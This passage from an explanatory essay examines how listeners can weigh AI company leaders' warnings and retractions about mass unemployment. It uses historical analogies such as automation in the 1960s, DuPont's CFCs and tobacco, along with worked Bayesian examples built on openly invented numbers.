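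That list is also biased, because people remember the denials that proved false. Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, denied that they caused diseases of the immune system, and lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy in 1995. Four years later an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that the implants caused these diseases. Honest and dishonest companies would both usually deny such harm, so listeners can learn little from a denial.

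Companies rarely warn about their own products, but rarity alone doesn't make a warning informative. Suppose that 5 in 100 company leaders who are worried about their product warn the public, and 5 in 100 who are not worried do the same for publicity. Hearing a warning then doesn't help anyone tell which kind of leader is speaking. If only 1 in 100 of the unworried leaders would warn, and there were equal numbers of each kind, five out of six warnings would come from worried leaders. A warning is evidence of worry only if unworried leaders find warning less attractive than worried ones do, and that depends on the product.

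No tobacco executive could have sold more cigarettes by announcing that they caused cancer, so if one had said so in 1954, listeners could have taken it as sincere. It is less clear whether sellers of labour-saving machines also avoid talking about the harm. In the 1950s and 1960s, most businessmen who spoke about automation were reassuring. Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called the fears "just plain silly", according to Time's *Automation*. He said the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950 despite dial telephones, and the number of accountants by 71 percent despite new office machines. Robinson quotes no manufacturer who agreed with Snyder, and a vice-president of General Electric told him that the computer industry was providing a million jobs.

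If AI companies warn of mass unemployment because it advertises their products, it is strange that so few sellers of earlier labor-saving machines did the same. Part of the explanation may be that unions were much stronger then, and a manufacturer who frightened them could expect strikes at his customers' plants. Another part is that sellers could speak to buyers separately, so a salesman could show a factory manager how much a machine would save in wages while his chairman told the newspapers that automation created jobs. AI developers can also tell buyers and the public different things, and by mid-2026 several seemed to be doing so.

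Reassurances deserve as much checking as warnings. Fairless was right about the decade he measured, when the number of telephone operators in the United States grew from about 200,000 to about 360,000. Automatic exchanges later eliminated nearly all of those jobs. Fairless did not say when his argument might stop holding, and Snyder gave no evidence that his own had begun to hold.

### How close the analogies are

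The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for reading a warning about AI and jobs.

| Case | Had outsiders already shown the harm? | Does the harm come from what buyers pay for? | What it cost the company | Was the warning true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder on automation, 1962–63 | no, government economists disagreed | yes, the saved labour | $25 to $1,000 a machine | not in the 1960s |
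| DuPont on CFCs, 1986–88 | yes | no | about 2 percent of sales, partly recovered | yes |
| Philip Morris on smoking, 1999–2009 | yes | no | fees and limits on advertising | yes |
| Zuckerberg on the internet, 2019 | yes | partly, since advertisers pay for reach | almost nothing | yes |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | no | partly, the convincing text | some goodwill among researchers | not for that model |
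| AI leaders on jobs, since 2025 | only for young workers, and economists dispute the cause | yes, the saved labour | mostly public hostility | not yet known |

Tobacco is the most common comparison, but it is a poor guide to whether AI companies' warnings are sincere. Smokers buy cigarettes for the nicotine and the habit, and cancer is an unwanted side effect. An employer who buys software to do the work of ten junior analysts is paying for the very thing the analysts fear. A tobacco company that exaggerated the danger of smoking would lose customers, while an AI company that exaggerates its software's power to replace people may win some. The cigarette makers' long denial of harm is therefore not evidence that Amodei is sincere. Nor is it evidence that AI companies are lying, since the tobacco companies lied to make their product seem harmless.

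The CFC case is more useful as a guide to how companies respond to regulation. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it had a substitute to sell and a treaty would bind its competitors too. Anthropic has also asked for rules that bind its competitors, in its proposals to slow the replacement of workers. But AI developers have no safer product to sell to an employer who wants fewer staff, which suggests they will find it harder than DuPont did to support a rule that actually limits sales.

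Snyder is the closest case, since he sold labour-saving products and warned about lost jobs. His words can be read as marketing just as easily as Amodei's. But given the dues, the foundation with the union and his years of attention to the subject, he probably meant what he said. He was still wrong. Snyder gave a figure that anyone can compare with an official count, whereas Altman never published the forecast he withdrew.

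Amodei may not be wrong for the same reason. Snyder's TransfeRobot oiled clock bearings, whereas professionals now judge AI's work to be as good as a professional's on most of the office tasks in OpenAI's own test. A man the TransfeRobot replaced could move to any of the thousands of jobs it could not do. The commission's remedy, more spending, worked because there were such jobs to create. If AI could do most of the new jobs too, more spending would mainly buy more AI. The historical comparison therefore depends on whether AI will be able to do most of those jobs, and nothing that happened in the 1960s can show whether it will.

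Two other differences make Amodei's claim harder to judge than Snyder's. Snyder was describing the present, so listeners could immediately compare his figure with the Labor Department expert's, while Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. Automation was also only part of Snyder's business, and his company would have survived if factories had lost interest in robots. He therefore had less to gain from exaggerating what robots could do than Amodei, whose company sells only AI.

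As in the AI debate, some of the warnings in the 1960s came from people with no machines to sell. The sociologist Donald Michael, who popularised the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and automatic machines, also predicted the end of full employment, and Robinson found that he had no reliable figures either. Daniel Bell, another sociologist, who was then starting work on the commission, told Robinson that "Nobody knows a damn thing about it". The people who turned out to be right about that decade were mostly economists who had studied output and employment, and they reached their conclusion without settling whether Snyder was sincere.

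### What five cases can support

Three of the five warnings were true, but five cases are far too few to conclude that companies' warnings about their own products are right about 60 percent of the time. Even if the five were a random sample, a true rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent would be compatible with the result.

These cases are also far from a random sample. Writers on AI bring up Philip Morris, Facebook and GPT-2 because they resemble today's argument, and all of them are famous and American. A manufacturer whose warning in 1970 went unnoticed would not be on the list. The cases aren't independent either, because a co-author of the GPT-2 paper now gives the most prominent warning about jobs.

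In the three true warnings, DuPont, Philip Morris and Facebook conceded harm that scientists, journalists or officials had already documented. Only Snyder and OpenAI warned of a harm that outsiders had not yet established, and both were wrong about its scale or date. Amodei's 2025 forecast is also of a harm not yet established. Two failures are weak evidence against such forecasts, because even if half of them were right, two in a row would fail one time in four.

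A few cases can refute a sweeping claim more easily than they can show how often something happens. Snyder's case refutes the claim that sellers warn about their own products only when the danger is real. The GPT-2 episode refutes the claim that a danger must be imaginary if the first alarm about it was premature. DuPont's case shows that a company can support a rule because it profits from it, and the rule can still be right. None of these cases shows how likely it is that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear by 2030.

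A historian could do better by starting from a list compiled without warnings in mind. *Computers and Automation* published a directory of the computer industry every June. Someone could take every company in the 1962 edition, search the next ten years of newspapers and congressional hearings for what its leaders said about jobs, and record who warned, who reassured and who kept quiet. Comparing a hundred companies, instead of studying only Snyder, would show how unusual he was among people who sold machines, and whether those who warned had more to gain from it than those who did not.

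## Combining the evidence in a worked estimate

Most of the clues about the warnings, from lobbying reports to the history of tobacco, fit one reading only slightly better than the other, but they can still add up. A listener can start with rough odds that a forecast is true and multiply them by the *likelihood ratio* of each clue, which is the probability of seeing the clue if the forecast is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast is false.

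### From 20 percent to 50

The numbers in this example are invented. "Large disruption" here means that AI pushes US unemployment to at least 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's forecast, by May 2030. Before hearing from any AI company, a listener puts the chance of large disruption at 20 percent. She thinks the head of a company like Anthropic would warn the public 80 percent of the time if large disruption were coming, and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because a warning can help the company either way.

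In 100 situations like this one, disruption is coming in 20, and the leader warns in 16 of them. It isn't coming in the other 80, and he warns in 48 of those. He therefore gives 64 warnings, of which 16, or 25 percent, are correct. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate from 20 percent to 25 percent.

Now suppose the company also bets a large sum on its forecast. If disruption were coming, 30 percent of companies would do this, compared with 10 percent if it were not. On average, 4.8 of the 16 leaders with a true warning would bet, as would 4.8 of the 48 with a false one. Half of the leaders who bet would therefore have a true warning, so her estimate is now 50 percent.

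Odds make the arithmetic quicker. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The warning's ratio of 80/60 raises the odds from 1/4 to 1/3, which is a probability of 25 percent. The bet's ratio of 3 then raises the odds to 1, or 50 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| What changes | After the warning | After the warning and the bet |
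|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25% | 50% |
| she starts at 5 percent | 7% | 17% |
| she starts at 50 percent | 57% | 80% |
| leaders warn 80 percent of the time either way | 20% | 43% |
| leaders warn only 20 percent of the time when nothing is coming | 50% | 75% |
| the bet is only 1.5 times likelier if disruption is coming | 25% | 33% |
| every company that warns also bets | 25% | 25% |

The starting estimate matters most. Two people who agree about everything Amodei has said and done can still reach estimates of 17 and 80 percent because they began with different views of the economy. It would be more useful for them to discuss those views than to argue about Amodei.

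The 60 percent chance that leaders would warn even if no disruption were coming matters more to her estimate than the 80 percent chance that they would warn if it were. If leaders always warned when disruption was coming, her estimate would rise only to 29 percent. If they rarely warned when it wasn't, her estimate would rise to 50 percent. The dispute over whether the warnings are sincere or marketing is largely about how often leaders would give them without the danger.

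The last row shows what happens when clues are not independent. The bet's ratio of 3 has to hold among companies that have already warned. If the same publicity plan produces both the interview and the bet, someone who has heard the interview learns nothing more from the bet.

If the leader had said nothing, the same arithmetic would have lowered her estimate to 11 percent, because disruption would have been coming in only 4 of the 36 cases where a leader stayed silent. Anyone alarmed by a warning should therefore be somewhat reassured when a leader who could have warned does not.

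### Bias and knowledge

The 80 and 60 percent figures each combine two judgments about the speaker, one about expertise and one about bias. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) describes how people learn from a source who may be biased, and its parts can be checked by hand. In the model, an impartial expert says what is true, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a biased person says whatever suits their side, true or not, perhaps without realising it.

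Suppose 40 of every 100 such leaders are biased towards warning, and a third of the other 60 are experts. The biased leaders always warn. The 20 impartial experts warn only if disruption is coming, and half of the 40 impartial non-experts warn by chance either way. That makes 80 warnings if disruption is coming and 60 if it is not, the same figures as before.

If she knew that the leader was impartial, her estimate after the warning would be 33 percent instead of 25. If she knew instead that he was an expert, but still thought he was 40 percent likely to be biased, it would be 38 percent. In this example, knowing how much he knows matters more than knowing his motives, although the public argument is nearly all about motives.

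In this model, a warning against the leader's own interest is only as credible as an impartial person's. If his bias ran against warning, only an impartial leader would warn, and her estimate would again be 33 percent. She would still have to ask whether he knows anything about unemployment.

People seem able to make these adjustments when someone describes the source plainly, but the public has no agreed description of Amodei's bias. In Young and de-Wit's first study, 145 British adults read short dialogues in which one character told another what a source had said about a government policy in an imaginary country. The source was either a construction worker or the head of a policy institute, and either neutral or loyal to a party. Participants judged what the second character should believe, and their average answers were always within 10 points out of 100 of the model's predictions.

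Suleyman's knowledge is easier to assess if his forecast is split into claims about AI and claims about the economy. Company leaders have predicted AI progress well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. With the same adjustment, Suleyman's 18 months for automating office tasks could extend to August 2030.

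Attentive outsiders forecast AI progress almost as well as the leaders did, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and models reached 40.7 percent. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low. The leaders' advantage over outsiders therefore looks real but modest, and the leaders have no comparable record of forecasting employment well.

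### Amodei's warning of May 2025

*Does he believe it?* Suppose a listener starts with even odds that Amodei believes roughly what he said rather than exaggerating for effect. She then weighs three clues, again with invented ratios. He repeated his figures in June 2026, when the polls were hostile and his company was preparing a share sale, and she thinks a believer was twice as likely to do that as an exaggerator. Anthropic told investors, under legal liability, that it believes AI will rapidly transform every sector, and she gives that a ratio of 1.5. He has not put money on the forecast, which she counts only slightly against belief, at 0.8, because lawyers or a board might stop a believer too. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 to 1 that he believes it, or a probability of about 71 percent.

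A sceptic might think a calculating leader would have been just as likely as a sincere one to repeat the figures. Changing the 2 to a 1 then gives 55 percent. Under either estimate, he is more likely sincere than not. That is a fair judgment on the evidence so far, but a weak one, because a single internal forecast from before the interview could overturn it.

Amodei's forecast requires AI that can do most office tasks, employers who then cut jobs quickly, and too few new jobs to replace the old ones. Suppose the listener puts the chance of the first at 50 percent, the second at 50 percent if the first happens, and the third at 80 percent if both do. Multiplying these gives her a starting estimate of 20 percent. Amodei may know more than outsiders about the technology, and if he convinced her completely on that point, her estimate would rise to 40 percent. His authority gives her no reason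 to go higher, because the rest depends on employers and on businesses that do not exist yet.

Amodei could also tell outsiders more about the technology in May 2025 than he can now that the results of GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on office tasks, are public. Altman, who disagrees with Amodei about jobs, said in November 2026 that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts" of white-collar work, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

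The labour data count slightly against the forecast of disruption. Unemployment was only 4 percent in November 2026, according to PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026). Suppose so calm a market at this stage is 80 percent likely if disruption is coming by 2030 and 95 percent likely if it is not. An estimate of 25 percent then falls to 22. The first year and a half of data lowers the listener's estimate by nearly as much as the warning raised it, so she ends up about where her view of the economy started her, with reason to keep the forecast open.

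### Altman's retraction of May 2026

Altman had less to withdraw than the headlines suggested. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, quotes Altman saying on his brother's podcast a year earlier that "a lot of jobs will go away". Altman added that people have always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not believe this would ever run out. He was forecasting upheaval followed by new work, a different and milder claim than Amodei's 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

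Altman probably believed his retraction. He admitted a mistake in public and left himself little room to claim that he had been right all along. But the admission was convenient for a company about to sell shares. His later remarks are consistent with a change of mind more about the timing of AI's effects on jobs than about their direction. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that in October he was again saying AI will upend jobs, though he presented this to young people as an opportunity to start businesses.

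He gave little evidence for the new view and, according to Claims Journal, cited no job figures. His main example was that he had let an AI answer his Slack and email messages, found that he and others cared about hearing from a person, and went back to writing some replies himself. This is reasonable evidence about the head of a company whose colleagues want to hear from him, but much weaker evidence about a trainee who checks invoices. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which was hosting him, was among the companies that had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs.

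Suppose the warning's probabilities are reversed for the retraction, so that a leader would retract 60 percent of the time if disruption were still coming and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The retraction should then lower the listener's estimate from 25 percent back to 20. A reader of "jobs apocalypse cancelled" might lower it too far, to zero.

Even a fall to 20 is too much if she has already counted the labour data. Altman said he changed his mind because fewer jobs had been lost than he expected, and she can see that in the data herself. His retraction gives her new evidence only if he also drew on private information, such as what OpenAI's customers were doing with their staff, and he did not say that he had.

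### Common errors

People who admire a speaker often mistake his sincerity for accuracy. They may defend a forecast of job loss only by pointing out that the forecaster left a good job and has nothing to gain. Geoffrey Hinton is a useful example, because even critics of the industry rarely accuse him of selling anything. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would soon do better. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Hinton had conceded the mistake. He knew much less about the rest of radiologists' work than about image recognition.

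People who reply "he would say that, wouldn't he" usually make the opposite error and give an interested speaker's warning no weight at all. Textbooks on argument traditionally treated attacks on a speaker's credibility as a fallacy, but *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes more recent work which holds that facts about the speaker are often legitimate evidence. Still, ignoring the warning is right only if the speaker would have warned just as often without the danger. Some critics go further and treat a seller's warning as a reason to think that jobs are safe. That follows only if company leaders warn *more* often when there is no danger, and no one has given a reason why they would.

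A third mistake is to treat any expense as a signal, especially a large one. A news story may report that a company gave $20 million, or that its founders pledged 80 percent of their shares, without asking how many companies that doubted the forecast would have spent the same, as the signalling models require. If 30 percent of believers and 30 percent of doubters would have done it, the ratio is 1 and the estimate does not change, however large the sum.

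Clues that share a cause are easy to count more than once when they appear as separate headlines. Mousicos described Suleyman in June as the latest AI leader to walk back his comments, a few weeks after Altman and Amodei had softened theirs. If each reversal is half as likely when disruption is coming as when it isn't, counting them as three independent clues cuts the odds to an eighth and lowers an estimate of 25 percent to 4 percent. But if all three men were responding to the same hostile polls or the same calm jobs reports, their reversals amount to one clue, and the estimate falls only to 14 percent.

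The same thing happens on the alarmed side. Axios reported that scores of chief executives in many industries were working out when AI could replace staff. Some of them had presumably formed their expectations by listening to AI companies, so the report is not fully independent support for Amodei. A listener can check for this by asking what each person would have believed if the others had never spoken.

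Writers who generalize about what "AI companies say" often judge one company by another's conduct. Rogelberg's article put Altman's retraction and Amodei's gentler remarks under one headline, as if both men were walking back the same prediction. Amodei repeated his original figures within weeks, so a reader who had inferred his position from Altman's would have been wrong. Likewise, OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it had promised for safety research is poor evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Evidence about one company can apply to another when they are in the same position, for instance because both sell to the same employers, but the writer should then say what they share.

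Reversals also tend to face less scrutiny than warnings. In Rogelberg's article, Amodei "once claimed" that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs (the article leaves out "entry-level"), and the two leaders are now "admitting they were wrong". Unlike "claimed", "admitting" implies that the statement is true. Yet the same article reports that both companies were preparing share sales, which a sceptic would have mentioned first if the leaders had switched from reassurance to warning. A fair reader would ask the same questions of both statements: what the speaker gained, what new evidence he gave, and whether he set a date by which he could be proven wrong. Altman's retraction does no better than Amodei's warning on the first two and worse on the third.

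### A regulator, a journalist and a worker

A regulator can often decide what to prepare for without settling whether Amodei is sincere. Suppose a law extending unemployment benefits automatically in a crisis would cost $5 billion to set up and would prevent $50 billion of hardship if large disruption came. The law is worth having if the chance of that disruption is above 10 percent. A scheme that cost $20 billion and prevented the same hardship would be worth having only above 40 percent. If Amodei's warning raised her estimate from 20 to 25 percent, neither decision would change. The increase would matter only for a scheme that prevented the same hardship and cost between $10 billion and $12.5 billion.

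She should also use powers that other listeners lack to get stronger evidence. She could ask every large developer for the same records, showing which kinds of customers hand whole tasks to AI, and then ask a sample of those customers how many junior staff they hired. She should accept some of this information in confidence. In Ding's model, a public warning can prompt a rival to speed up, and adding a narrower confidential channel makes this much less common. The model concerns dangerous capabilities, but developers would have a similar reason to keep customer records from competitors.

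Journalists should make each new warning easier to judge than the last. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, a study of expert reports in an Australian court case, draws on questions that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed for deciding when to rely on an expert. The questions cover the person's expertise, the field the question belongs to, the basis for the opinion, and whether other experts agree. Asking Amodei these questions would show that his field is AI, while the forecast belongs mostly to labour economics, and that he and McCrory disagree.

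Then the interviewer should ask for the missing probability: "How likely, out of a hundred?" She will get either a figure that people can check or a refusal that she can print. She should keep a dated file of the speaker's exact words, note his commercial interest each time, and use the same verbs to report him when he changes his mind. When three leaders say the same thing in one month, she should find out whether they have separate reasons or share one.

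Whether the companies are sincere matters least to workers. Suppose a student hoping for a junior office job has a 50 percent chance of failing to find one if large disruption comes and a 15 percent chance if it doesn't. If the warning leads her to raise her estimate of the chance of disruption from 20 to 25 percent, her overall risk rises from 22 percent to just under 24 percent. That increase is hardly a reason to leave college or change her degree.

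Evidence about her own occupation matters far more. Lichtenberg notes that McCrory pointed to government projections of slower growth through 2034 for technical writers, data entry workers and customer support staff. She can also check how many junior posts are advertised in her city and what last year's graduates from her course are doing now. None of this evidence comes from Amodei. If she learned that firms near her had halved the number of trainees they hire, so that her risk of not finding a post was 40 percent with or without a national crisis, she would have good reason to apply more widely, learn to use the tools those firms have bought, or choose a specialism where they are still hiring.
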